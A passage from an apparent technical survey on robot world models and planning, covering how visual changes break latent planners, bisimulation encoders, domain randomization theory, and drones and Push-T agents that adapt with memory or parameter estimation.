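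Even with the true rules, the agents performed well below the level that training on the new mazes would have given. The search still relied on MuZero's learned value estimates and policy network, which had not adapted to the new mazes. In a separate test on familiar tasks, Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with a breadth-first search, which expands every action whether or not the policy favours it. Performance collapsed, even with the true rules. They attributed this to value estimates being least reliable for actions the policy rarely takes. Later work by He and colleagues found that removing the policy's guidance usually hurt planning more with MuZero's learned model than with the true one. Errors in the model and in the value estimates therefore both do more harm when the search tries actions the policy rarely takes.

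Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, measured how much planning contributes. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, and tested them on new levels. MuZero scored 0.50 on average, out of a maximum of 1. A similar agent without a model scored 0.36. When that agent also learned a model but never planned with it, its score rose to 0.45. Most of MuZero's advantage on new levels therefore came from what the network learned by fitting a model, and the rest came from planning during training and play combined.

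New tasks were much harder than new levels. In the Meta-World robot-arm benchmark, MuZero trained on ten tasks and succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at them, but in only 26.5% of attempts at new tasks. With 45 training tasks, its success rates were 77.2% and 17.7%. The agent without a model succeeded in 6.8% of attempts at new tasks after training on ten tasks, and 10.8% after training on 45. Planning and model learning therefore helped, but MuZero still failed in most attempts at new tasks. Anand and colleagues suggest that its model may represent mainly what mattered for the training tasks.

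A more recent test shows one way extra search can be wasted. *GOALPOST* (2026) studies AdaJEPA, a method that adapts a latent world model during deployment, on an object-pushing task. Most of the benefit came from a single shift applied to all the predicted latent states, which has the same effect as moving the goal. With that shift added, the frozen model planned at least as well as the unshifted model did with 3 to 10 times as many rounds of search. Random shifts of the same size didn't help.

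A shared error in the plans' predicted positions can change which plan ranks highest, unlike a shared error in their scores. Suppose the goal is at 10 metres, and the model predicts that one plan ends at 9 metres and another at 10.5. The planner picks the second. If every plan actually ends 0.8 metres further on than predicted, the first would end at 9.8 metres and the second at 11.3. A longer search would find a plan predicted to end at exactly 10 metres, and the robot would stop at 10.8. Aiming for 9.2 metres would correct the error with no extra search. But in the *GOALPOST* experiments, the size of this correction came from a model that had adapted to the new conditions, so an agent that stayed frozen would have needed another way to find it.

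## When the camera image differs from training

Replanning corrects a robot's course only if the new observations are accurate. A robot with a camera has to work out its position from an image. A coat of paint can change the latent state that the encoder produces, even if the robot, the objects and the physics stay the same.

### How new paint ruins a plan

The planners in this section mostly get their task as a picture of the goal. Write o for the current image, g for the goal image, E for the encoder and T for the model that predicts the next latent state. For a plan of H actions, the planner computes

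ẑ₀ = E(o),  ẑₖ₊₁ = T(ẑₖ, aₖ),  cost = ‖ẑ_H − E(g)‖²

and looks for the actions with the lowest cost. An unfamiliar image gives the wrong ẑ₀. The predictor then starts from a latent state unlike those in its training data, so it may make larger errors even for familiar actions. The cost is wrong as well, because it compares a prediction that began in the wrong place with a goal that the encoder may also have misplaced.

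Suppose the latent state is the robot's position along a corridor, in metres, and the motion model is perfect. The robot has to reach 10 metres. Someone has repainted the corridor since training, and the encoder now gives positions that are 0.5 metres too low. When the robot is at 10, the encoder gives 9.5, so the planner keeps the robot moving until it reaches 10.5, where the predicted distance to the goal is zero. Replanning more often doesn't help, because every new image produces the same error. The robot misses by half a metre despite its perfect motion model, whereas the robot in the previous section ended within millimetres of its target with a motion model that was wrong by 20%. If there were a drop at 10.2 metres, this robot would go over it, and its predictions would not show the danger.

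The example assumes that the goal picture was taken before the repainting. With a new picture, the encoder puts the goal at 9.5 too, so the errors cancel and the robot stops at 10. But they cancel exactly only because the encoder shifts every position by the same amount. If the paint instead compresses the scale, so that the encoder gives 5 + 0.1x at position x, the start appears to be at 5 and the goal at 6, and the planner commands a move of 1 metre instead of 10. Each new plan covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so after ten plans the robot is still 3.5 metres short.

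*PhyLatent* (2026) applies the same corruption to the current image and the goal image, but changes of background and texture still caused clear failures in two of its simulated tasks, one in navigation and one in reaching. Frequent replanning doesn't remove the problem either. In *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) had frozen planners replan after every action on blurred, darkened and otherwise corrupted images. In most settings, updating the model's weights during the run solved more tasks than keeping them frozen.

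### Colour, size and shape in Push-T

Maes and colleagues measured how much such changes cost three latent planners on Push-T, the block-pushing task. LeWM and PLDM learn their encoders from recordings of the task, while DINO-WM learns only a predictor on top of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder. In the table, the canvas is the background, and the anchor is a green T drawn on it as a visual reference. The figures are percentages of successful trials:

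| What changes | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Canvas colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Pusher colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Anchor colour | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Pusher size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Anchor size | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Pusher shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Changing the canvas colour doesn't affect the physics, but it cuts LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 6%. The results for changes to the size and shape of the pusher and block are harder to interpret, because these changes also affect what happens on contact. PLDM did as well with a new pusher shape as with no change, but recolouring the pusher reduced its success rate to 8%.

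The same paper's main table reports much higher success rates with nothing changed: 94% for LeWM, 78% for PLDM and 92% for DINO-WM. The starts and goals in those tests came from an expert's recordings, like the training data. Those in the table above came from recordings of a policy acting at random, which leave the pusher and the block in arrangements that an expert seldom produces. This difference lowered LeWM's success rate from 94% to 51% before any colour changed, so only the further drop to 6% is due to the canvas.

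The choice of baseline matters even more for DINO-WM. An earlier paper, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), reports the same figures for the altered scenes, but next to a baseline of 94% from expert recordings. Recolouring the pusher appears to cause a large drop from that baseline, but almost none from the 20% baseline. The small drop doesn't show that DINO-WM copes well with the new colour, because a success rate of 20% can't fall much further.

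The 50.8% equals 130 successes in 256 trials. The other figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 trials each, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. The drop to 6% is far too large to be chance. These planners also completed each 25-step plan before planning again, and episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so they encoded the scene only about twice. Prediction error correlates only weakly with success in these models, so an operator could hardly have identified the bad plans in advance.

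Maes and colleagues also tested LeWM across a continuous range of canvas colours. Success stayed high for greens and colours near the original white, but collapsed towards red, blue and purple. They suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between foreground and background instead of the geometry of the task, and that green did less harm because the anchor is green. A green canvas presumably makes the anchor hard to see, yet it did much less harm than recolouring the anchor, which leaves it visible. Unfamiliar colours may therefore reduce LeWM's success more than losing sight of the anchor does.

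All the models tolerated a few extra squares laid over the image, but success fell quickly as more appeared. Moving distractors can be worse. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses rectangles that slide along the edge of the image. In its standard test, every model trained with two of them in view, and LeWM failed even at the smallest number tested. The paper's own model separates features that the robot can control from those it can't, and it kept working in every configuration. So putting distractors in the training images isn't always enough, and the features that the training objective rewards the model for keeping also matter.

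### States that behave alike

LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the latent state of the next image instead of the image itself. A still background is the easiest thing to predict, so a latent state that mostly encodes the background can produce a low training loss. DINO-WM's encoder is fixed, but its features also encode the background, and its predictor was trained with only one background.

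Bisimulation offers a way to define which differences between states matter. Two states count as alike if they give the same reward now and lead to states that are themselves alike. For a given policy, the distance between states s and s′ is

d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ W(P(·|s), P(·|s′))

Here P(·|s) is the distribution of the next state, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The work of moving some probability is its amount times the distance it moves.

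On the six-cell floor from the first section, a photograph of cell B with white walls and another with red walls differ in most pixels. The distance between them is still zero because the rewards and the next cells are the same. Cells A and B may look nearly identical in the same light, but moving right earns −1 in A and 10 in B, so the distance between them is at least 11.

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, add a small trainable encoder h on top of the frozen DINOv2 encoder f. The planner then works with w = h(f(o)), which is a twelfth of the size of DINO-WM's latent state. For two recorded transitions, one with action a and next image o⁺ and the other with state w′ and action a′, the objective is

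L = ‖h(f(o⁺)) − T(w, a)‖² + λ (‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)²

The first term trains the model to predict the next latent state. The second term, weighted by λ, pushes the distance between two states to match γ times the distance between their predicted successors. Toso and colleagues left out the reward difference because their recordings can be used for any goal and contain no task rewards.

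If the distances matched for every pair, and the successors were among the states compared, the largest distance D could be at most γD. With γ below 1, D would have to be zero, and every scene would have the same latent state. To prevent this, Toso and colleagues add a term that keeps the latent states spread out. They exempt the direction in which the states vary most from this term, because in DINOv2's features that direction mostly reflects background and layout.

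The exemption seems to be a major reason why the background has little effect on the latent states. After 50 rounds of training with a standard spreading term, the same maze position still had clearly different latent states under different backgrounds. After 40 more rounds with the exemption, those differences had largely disappeared, though the longer training may have contributed.

Dropping the reward could also weaken safety, because a penalty for entering a forbidden area would no longer train the encoder to distinguish that area. The power cable from the first section doesn't affect the robot's motion, so the objective encourages the encoder to ignore it. The same would apply to a line painted on a factory floor to mark where people walk.

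### When randomized backgrounds are enough

Toso and colleagues compared their model with DINO-WM in PointMaze, where a ball has to roll to a target. They also trained a version of DINO-WM with domain randomization, which varies the simulator during training. In this case, 40% of the training runs had altered background colours or gradients. All three planners looked five steps ahead and faced 50 pairs of start and goal in each condition. Toso and colleagues report relative losses, which convert to these success rates, in percent:

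| Background | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, randomized | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80 | 82 | 78 |
| Slight change | 72 | 82 | 80 |
| Colour gradient | 60 | 82 | 76 |
| Large colour change | 56 | 68 | 86 |
| Large colour gradient | 48 | 64 | 78 |
| Moving dots | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Under the slight change, the ordinary gradient and the moving dots, the randomized model did at least as well as JEPA-Bisim, without a new encoder or objective. It did worse under the two large changes. Toso and colleagues describe the large gradient as outside the range of backgrounds used in training. On that gradient, JEPA-Bisim's lead over the randomized model is 7 episodes out of 50, which could be chance, while its lead of 15 over plain DINO-WM is much less likely to be chance. A designer who can list the likely backgrounds might reasonably start with randomization.

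On Push-T, Toso and colleagues trained both models on only 1,000 samples and did not test randomization. In the unaltered scene, JEPA-Bisim solved 36% of tasks and DINO-WM solved 48%. Across the five altered scenes, JEPA-Bisim lost an average of 8% of its success rate, and DINO-WM lost 48%. DINO-WM still solved slightly more tasks under the two mildest changes (38% against 36%), but under the large colour change it solved 14% and JEPA-Bisim solved 32%.

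The new objective also depends on a good pretrained encoder. When Toso and colleagues trained the whole encoder from scratch in PointMaze, the success rate fell from 68% on the original background to 26% under the large colour change. On average, that model lost more of its success than plain DINO-WM did.

### Depth images, masks and edited images

Another approach is to give the model an input that doesn't show paint. A depth image records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. A segmentation mask labels each pixel by what it belongs to, for instance white for a racing gate and black for everything else. SkyDreamer, a drone-racing agent described in the next section, uses masks.

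These inputs look much the same in simulation and reality because they leave out information, some of which the task may require. A depth image can't show whether a traffic light is red, and a thin cable lying on the floor hardly appears in it. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, point out that a gate mask removes background scenery that can help a drone find its way when no gate is in view. The mask also removes the horizon, which shows which way is down.

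One of their own experiments suggests that such cues can help a robot work out where it is, even when they come from objects that play no part in the task. They trained a simulated drone on colour images and added two gates beside the track that it didn't have to fly through. The drone learned to point its camera at these gates as well as at the ones on its route, although the reward included nothing about where the camera pointed.

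Another trained network usually produces the mask from the camera image, and new paint or lighting may cause that network to fail too.

In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary images but edited out whatever the model couldn't handle. Their real robot arm moved a green pepper to a pan in a toy kitchen. One network proposed several plans, DINO-WM predicted a video of each, and a vision-language model rejected unsafe plans and picked the best of the rest. They then added objects that were not in DINO-WM's training data, including a kettle and a pressure cooker. Without the editing, these objects warped or vanished in the predicted videos. The arm succeeded in only 2 of 10 trials and had collisions in 4, because the vision-language model couldn't detect a collision with an obstacle that was missing from the video.

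In their remedy, DINO-WM first predicts the result of a familiar plan, and the vision-language model flags any object that disappears during the prediction. Other programs cut that object out of the current image and fill the hole with plausible background. DINO-WM predicts each plan again from the cleaned image, and the system pastes the object back into every predicted frame at the right depth. If a plan would send the arm into the kettle, these frames show the arm passing through it, so the vision-language model can reject a plan whose path would look clear without the kettle.

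| Method | Successes in 10 trials | Collisions in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM on the unedited image | 2 | 4 |
| Reject predictions far from the training data | 0 | 1 |
| Remove unfamiliar objects, then paste them back | 7 | 1 |

Rejecting every doubtful prediction kept collisions low, but the arm never finished its task, much like the shielded agents that got stuck in the gridworlds.

Ten trials per method is very few. DINO-WM had also learned from 500 recordings of the same real robot, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from simulation. The dynamics model stayed frozen, but the team fine-tuned the decoder, which turns latent states back into images, on 80 further recordings that included distracting objects. The method handles only stationary objects.

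### A real drone flying on rendered images

When a robot works in simulation but fails in reality, the failure alone doesn't show whether the physics or the camera image caused it. Romero and colleagues separated the two by flying a real drone that received simulated camera images, a setup called hardware in the loop.

A DreamerV3 agent learned entirely in simulation to race a drone through gates. Its only input is a 64 × 64 pixel colour image, and its outputs are the total thrust and three rotation rates. For the real flights, the frozen agent ran on a computer on the ground. The renderer used in training produced the image that the simulated camera would show, the agent chose a command, and a radio link sent it to the drone. The flights therefore tested the agent with real air, motors and battery, but not with real camera images.

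Any change from the fully simulated flight must therefore come mainly from the physics and the communication link. Suppose an agent completes 95% of laps in simulation, 92% on the real drone with rendered images, and 40% with the drone's own camera. The physics and link then account for 3 points of the drop, and the camera accounts for the other 52. This split is approximate because the physical and visual differences can interact. For example, vibration blurs a real image but not a rendered one.

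Romero and colleagues completed the hardware-in-the-loop part of this comparison. On a figure-of-eight track, the real drone closely matched the simulated drone's path and speed, and reached up to 9 metres per second. It also kept its camera on the next gate, as it had in simulation. The team had entered this drone's mass, inertia and maximum thrust into the simulator, and the physical gap between simulation and reality was small. They report a comparison on one track and no success rate over repeated flights, so the results give little evidence about rare crashes.

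It also doesn't show whether the encoder would work with a real camera. Romero and colleagues leave that open and suggest more realistic rendering or a different kind of input. After training in simulation, Zanatta and colleagues' drone flew through a corridor using real depth images, but at about 1 metre per second.

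## Training on varied simulations and inferring the real one

In the previous section's maze, domain randomization varied only the background, but designers can also vary the physics. Before each training episode, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength, and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. The agent therefore trains on a family of simulators, and the designers hope that the real environment behaves like another member of that family.

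The agent doesn't see the values the program drew. It can use one policy that works tolerably across the whole family of simulations, or it can infer from experience which one it is in and act accordingly.

### Two floors

Suppose a robot has to stop at a mark. On a rough floor, a push of size u moves it u metres. On a smooth floor, the same push moves it 2u metres. Half of the training episodes take place on each floor. The robot may start at any distance from the mark, on either side, so its starting position doesn't reveal which floor it is on.

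If the robot's model sees only the current position and the push u, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 1.5u, which is wrong on both floors. To cover 9 metres, the planner chooses a push of 6. The robot then stops 3 metres short on the rough floor and 3 metres too far on the smooth one. Each later push leaves a third of the remaining distance.

A robot with memory can make the same first push and see how far it went. If it moved 6 metres, the floor is rough, and if it moved 12, the floor is smooth. The second push can then be exact. The table shows the remaining distance in metres, with a minus sign when the robot is past the mark:

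| Pushes made | No memory, rough | No memory, smooth | Memory, rough | Memory, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The robot without memory has to compromise. Pushing by the full distance works perfectly on the rough floor, but on the smooth floor it makes the robot jump back and forth between 9 metres before the mark and 9 metres after it. Pushing by half the distance works perfectly on the smooth floor but is slower on the rough one.

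No compromise works for some families of simulators. Suppose the floor is always rough, but half of the simulators have the motor wired backwards, so that a push of u moves the robot −u metres. The average predicted movement is zero, so the planner predicts no benefit from pushing. Without memory, any rule that brings the robot closer to its goal with one wiring takes it further away with the other. A robot with memory can tell which wiring it has after one push.

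Memory doesn't make that first push safe. If the two-floor example had a drop 2 metres beyond the mark, a first push of 6 would send the robot over the edge on the smooth floor. A first push of 1 would reveal which floor the robot was on just as well, and it could still reach the mark on its second push. An agent is likely to learn such a careful test only if overshooting was penalized in training.

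The real floor may also be more slippery than any in the family, in which case the robot's best guess is the smooth floor. As with the replanning robot, the outcome depends on how wrong that guess is. If a push of u moves the robot 3u metres, it still settles at the mark after a few pushes, but if the same push moves it 5u metres, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

### What the theory guarantees

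*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) derives limits on how much return an agent loses when it trains this way. The analysis assumes M simulators. Each episode runs for H steps in one simulator chosen at random, and each step earns a reward of at most 1. Training produces the policy with the highest average return across the simulators, and this policy may use everything the agent has seen since the episode began.

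They measure how far the trained policy's return in the real environment falls below the best return any policy could earn there. This shortfall differs from the transfer gap because it compares two policies in the same environment.

For the main step of the proof, suppose that some policy has a shortfall of at most C in every simulator. Its average shortfall is then at most C, and so is the trained policy's, because the trained policy has the highest average return. The trained policy's M shortfalls therefore add up to at most MC, and since shortfalls can't be negative, none of them can exceed MC. If reality is one of the M simulators, the trained policy's shortfall in reality is also at most MC.

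With ten simulators and C = 3, the trained policy could lose nothing in nine of them and 30 in the tenth, which might be the real one. Training for the highest average allows this, which is one reason to train instead for the simulators where the policy does worst.

The remaining task is to find a policy with a small C. When the simulators are clearly distinct, such a policy can first visit the situations in which they differ, rule out the simulators that don't fit, and then act according to the one that remains. The shortfall then grows only as a power of log H. When some simulators are too similar to tell apart, the bound grows roughly as √H, and for some families of simulators no policy can do better. A shortfall of exactly √H would be 10% of the available reward over 100 steps and 1% over 10,000. The constants in the bound can be large, so these figures show only the trend.

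The result requires a policy with memory. In the worst case, a policy without memory keeps losing reward at every step, as the robot with the unknown wiring would.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Reality is a member of the family.
- Training finds the best policy for the family, which real training may not do.
- From any state, the agent can reach any other within a limited number of steps on average.

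When friction can take any value in a range, no draw will match reality exactly, so Chen and colleagues adjust the first assumption. They require that some share of the draws be close to reality and that the policy's return vary smoothly among them. The main term of the bound is divided by that share. Suppose a draw counts as close if every parameter falls within the correct tenth of its range. With one parameter, a tenth of the draws are close, but with three independent parameters only one in a thousand is. Widening the ranges makes the family more likely to contain reality but makes simulators close to reality rarer.

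The last assumption matters most for safety because it rules out irreversible mistakes. Chen and colleagues prove that without it, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H. Suppose one of two bridges will collapse, and the simulators differ only in which one. The robot can't find out without stepping onto a bridge, and if it chooses wrongly, it loses all later reward. The theory therefore explains how an agent can recover its performance while it learns about its surroundings, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will survive while it does so.

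The bounds also get worse quickly as the family of simulators grows. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) point out that the bound for distinct simulators grows with the cube of their number, and they attribute this partly to ignoring data from the real system. They study an alternative that uses recordings of the real system to set the randomization. It fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters, with the mean and spread that make the recorded transitions most probable. Given enough recordings, the distribution provably narrows to the true parameters, provided that the family includes the real system and the recordings contain enough information to identify it.

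An agent trained on the fitted family of simulators can run on the robot without further training, but the transfer isn't zero-shot, because the simulators were chosen using real data. The proof also covers only the parameters, not how much more return the agent will get.

### Four ways to arrange a room

How much variety an agent needs is an empirical question. The drone that flew a corridor partly without sensor data came from an experiment designed to answer it. Zanatta and colleagues trained four Dreamer agents in a simulated room 16 metres long and 7 metres wide, with five tall panels as obstacles. The start and the goal varied in every case, but the panels did not vary in the same way:

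- The first agent always had the same layout.
- The second had five layouts, one of which was the first agent's.
- The third had new positions in every episode, from a sequence designed to cover the room evenly.
- The fourth also had new positions in every episode, but the program drew each one independently, so the panels sometimes stood in clusters.

All four agents trained with random variation in the low-level flight controller, so the comparison isolates the effect of the layouts. Each trained agent then flew 200 simulated episodes in each of the four kinds of room, and 200 more in a room with ten randomly placed obstacles, which none of them had trained in. The figures are percentages of episodes:

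| Training layouts | Success, own layouts | Lowest success, other agents' layouts | Success, ten obstacles | Crashes, ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed | 99.5 | 72.5 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| Five fixed | 88.5 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
| Random, evenly spread | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 | 27.0 |
| Random, independent | 88.0 | 91.5 | 67.0 | 32.5 |

The agent trained on one layout scored best in the room it trained in and worst in other rooms, so anyone who tested only in the training room would have chosen it. Training on five layouts was enough for other rooms with five panels, but it gave almost no advantage in the room with ten obstacles, where both agents trained on continuously varied positions did clearly better.

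The difference between those two agents is less certain, because a lead of 72 to 67 over 200 episodes could be chance and the results come from one training run per agent. Zanatta and colleagues suggest that completely random layouts made it harder for training to converge on a good policy.

Almost every failed flight ended in a crash, and time ran out in at most 1% of episodes, so when these agents performed worse, they were also less safe. They had no mechanism for stopping when uncertain. The reward included no separate penalty for crashing, although a crash prevented the agent from collecting more reward.

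Before policy training, the fourth agent's world model was the best at predicting depth images across the different rooms, yet the third agent flew better. In several of the planning experiments described earlier, more accurate prediction also did not lead to better control.

The team then flew all four agents on a real quadrotor without further training. In a corridor with five panels, much like the simulated room, each agent flew three times towards a goal 12 metres away. All 12 flights succeeded, although the narrowest gap was 0.95 metres wide. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects in place of panels, the agent trained on one layout failed all three flights, while the other three agents succeeded in all nine of theirs.

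These 24 flights are direct evidence that varied training can determine whether a frozen agent works on real hardware. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable the successful agents are, because an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would still complete three flights in a row about one time in five. The real flights also don't show a difference between the agent trained on five layouts and the two trained with random positions, though the tests in the simulated room with ten obstacles do.

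### Estimating a drone's parameters in flight

While the robot on the two floors needed to remember only one push, a racing drone has to estimate many unknown properties at once while flying. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a Dreamer agent to do this. Its inputs are a mask of the racing gates, the drone's rotation rates, the speeds of its four motors, and the relative positions of the next gates on the track. It commands the motors directly, 90 times a second.

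In each training episode, the simulator changes most of the drone's physical parameters by up to 30%, its maximum motor speed by up to 20% and the angles of its camera by up to 5 degrees. The agent never receives these values as inputs, but training uses them as targets. The world model has to use its internal state to output the drone's true position, speed and parameters. This pushes the recurrent network to collect evidence about the parameters from how the drone responds to commands.

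After training, the weights stay fixed and only the recurrent state changes. If the agent commands full power and the motors reach a lower speed than usual, the next recurrent state can encode a lower maximum speed, and the actor, which reads this state, can take a wider turn. No separate program has to identify parameters such as maximum speed.

Verraest and colleagues checked the estimates on 20 simulated drones with different parameters. The estimates converged within 50 to 100 steps, or about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, before the drone reached the first gate. The agent estimated maximum motor speed, thrust and how fast the motors respond well, and the effects of single propellers moderately well. Its drag estimates were no better than guesses from the training range. In general, it could identify properties that strongly affect its sensor readings. This fits the theory, in which an agent can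 quickly tell simulators apart only if they produce clearly different transitions.

The estimates can also drift. The world model was trained on sequences of at most 256 steps, just under 3 seconds, whereas the test flights lasted 2,000 steps. The estimates were more accurate in some training runs than in others, but this had little effect on how well the drone flew.

### A dying battery and a tilted camera

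In the clearest demonstration on a real drone, a draining battery lowered the maximum motor speed from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second over five laps. The final value was below the training range of 2,480 to 3,720, and in training the maximum had stayed constant within each episode. The agent's estimate of the maximum still followed the decline, and the drone changed its path and finished all five laps.

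Motor speeds are among the agent's inputs, so it can observe the maximum speed almost directly. Its success in estimating this value far outside the training range may therefore not extend to properties that it must infer indirectly. On a larger track, where the drone reached an estimated 21 metres per second, the agent completed five of six two-lap flights. The one crash involved a different drone, whose camera angles lay outside the training range. Verraest and colleagues consider this the likely cause. One flight with a weak battery and one crash are too little evidence to establish how far outside its training range the agent can estimate values, but they suggest that the limit depends on the parameter.

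On three smaller set-ups, the drone completed all 75 laps that the team counted. They excluded one other flight, which ended early because the agent's position estimate never triggered the switch to the next gate. They then relaxed the condition for switching. In one set-up, they had to cover part of the room that the vision system repeatedly misidentified as a gate. On the larger track, the drone audibly touched a gate in three of its five successful flights.

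The vision system relied on real data, so its transfer wasn't zero-shot. The network that produces the gate masks was trained on hundreds of labelled photographs of real gates. Another network, which made the simulated masks look more realistic, learned from about 4,000 real and rendered masks. The agent, however, learned to use motor commands in simulation.

### The price of randomization

*AirDreamer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Dreamer agent to fly a drone to a goal through unfamiliar obstacles, rather than race it around a known track. The agent used a depth camera and the drone's own state. In each training episode, the simulator changed the drone's mass by up to 10%, its inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio by up to 15%, and its drag by up to 25%. It also varied how quickly each motor responded.

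The real drone was a different model from the simulated one and had a different low-level controller. It completed six obstacle courses, with three trials on each and no tuning. On one course it started inside a C-shaped obstacle, a shape not used in training. It turned to look around, flew 3 metres away from the goal to get out, and then went round the obstacle.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version without randomized physics. It succeeded about 10% more often in the training simulator, but they report that it couldn't be deployed on real drones. A designer who compared the two versions only in simulation would therefore choose the wrong one. The paper gives no figures for real flights without randomization, so the size of randomization's benefit in real flight is unknown.

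Performance was also much lower in a second simulator with difficult maps, where the agent reached its goal in 59.3% of 150 runs. The best competing method succeeded in 54.0%, a difference of eight runs that could be due to chance.

This experiment is weaker evidence for inference than the SkyDreamer experiment. The agent's recurrent state could hold estimates of the drone's parameters, but nobody checked whether it does. The agent may instead have learned a way of flying that tolerates differences in those parameters. The team also flew only one real drone, so the flights don't show that the same frozen agent can adjust to several.

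A single map can apparently provide enough variety if the agent meets many different situations in it. Liu and colleagues kept the obstacles in fixed positions during training and found that this didn't cause overfitting, which seems to contradict the experiment with the four rooms. But they varied the obstacles' sizes, and their training area contained walls, narrow gaps and U-shaped traps.

### Remembering earlier episodes

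SkyDreamer's agent starts each flight with no evidence about the drone. A robot that keeps working in the same place could reuse evidence from earlier episodes. *LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory for this evidence to LeWM, the compact latent model from the Push-T experiments, and to a similar model.

After every action, the agent stores a short sequence of latent states and actions, the state that followed, and the error that a model of the original physics makes on that transition. Before each new plan, a network called the reader converts the whole memory into 16 numbers, which the predictor receives as an extra input. The weights never change. On the two floors, one number would be enough, such as the distance the robot moves per unit of push.

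Pinon and colleagues trained the model on simulations with varied friction, damping, motor strength, delays and altered commands. They then tested four kinds of change: values within the training range, values outside it, kinds of change that training didn't include, and several changes at once. The table gives the percentage of Push-T tasks solved by versions of LeWM:

| Version | Within range | Outside range | New kinds | Combined |
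|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original physics only | 64.9 | 54.3 | 76.5 | 32.7 |
| Varied physics, no memory | 56.3 | 50.3 | 66.5 | 32.0 |
| Varied physics, memory | 86.3 | 72.3 | 84.5 | 53.2 |
| Same, memory cleared after each episode | 67.9 | 59.8 | 75.2 | 42.0 |
| Same, memory from another simulator | 58.1 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 19.8 |

Without memory, a model trained on varied physics solved fewer tasks than one trained on a single set of physics, even when the test values lay within the range the first model had trained on. Pinon and colleagues explain that a predictor that can't tell the simulators apart learns their average, as in the two-floor example. With memory, the same varied training gave a clear advantage in every column.

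The model doesn't need much experience. In four altered simulators, its predictions of where a push would end were off by an average of 31 pixels with an empty memory, 12 pixels with one earlier episode in memory, and 10 pixels with 150 episodes.

Training for this version also used the simulator's true parameters as a guide, much as SkyDreamer's did. Without that guide, the success rate outside the range fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, still well above the 50.3% without memory.

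The benefit varied between tasks. On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, success outside the training range rose from 23.1% to 62.3% with the other base model. On a task where a simulated robot arm moves a cube, the same model gained only 4 to 8 points. For new kinds of change in the cube task, a method that updates weights during deployment reached 66.2%, compared with 61.4% for LeWM with memory.

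A memory can also become wrong when the environment changes. In the last row of the table, the agent planned with a memory from a different simulator, and on combined changes it solved fewer tasks than the model without memory. A robot would have the same problem if someone moved it to another floor without clearing its memory. When the physics switched every 25 episodes, an agent with a memory limited to the last 50 transitions adapted again within about ten episodes. Ten poor episodes do little harm in Push-T, but they could be too many for a robot near people.

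All the planning took place in simulators, but Pinon and colleagues tested prediction on recordings of a real robot arm. A memory from the same scene reduced the prediction error in 60 of 64 episodes, by 1.3% on average, and a memory from another scene increased it by 0.7%. The direction is encouraging, but an improvement this small might not change any of the robot's actions.

### Which evidence the model uses

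An agent with more evidence might do better for reasons other than inferring the physics. For example, the stored images could help it recognise the map. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling to Adapt* by changing the evidence and keeping everything else the same.

The main environment, MechanismGrid, is a 17 × 17 grid with hidden rules of movement. A rule may rotate every command by 90 degrees, add a wind that pushes the agent south, or make the agent bounce off walls. The world model receives the grid as an image. Its context is up to 256 records, each with an image, a random action and the image that followed, all produced under the current rules. An attention mechanism picks out the records relevant to a given action, and the model predicts that action's result with its weights frozen.

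The model trained on nine rules, one at a time, and was then tested on ten unseen pairs of those rules applied together. It predicted the agent's next cell correctly in 31.6% of cases without context and in 69.3% with 256 records as context.

In a separate run, Yan and colleagues altered the records and also measured how often a planner reached its goal with the model's predictions. The figures are percentages:

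| Context | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 7.7 |
| Current rules, same map | 69.1 | 42.3 |
| Current rules, different map | 69.1 | 40.8 |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0 | 2.4 |
| Actions shifted to the next record | 40.2 | 7.4 |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8 | 8.2 |

Records from a different map helped just as much with prediction, so the model wasn't relying on the layout. Attaching each action to the wrong images removed most of the benefit, which shows that the model needed correct pairs of actions and results. Repeating one record hardly helped, presumably because one move reveals little about two rules. Records made under the wrong rules were worse than none, as with the misplaced memory on Push-T.

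The agent collected its records by moving at random, which a walking robot could hardly do safely on a new floor.

### The gate that the model missed

In a related study, Yan and colleagues trained the model on many versions of each rule and then tested it on a version left out of training. One of these was a gate that blocks all sideways movement in even-numbered rows. With 256 records, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 87.3%.

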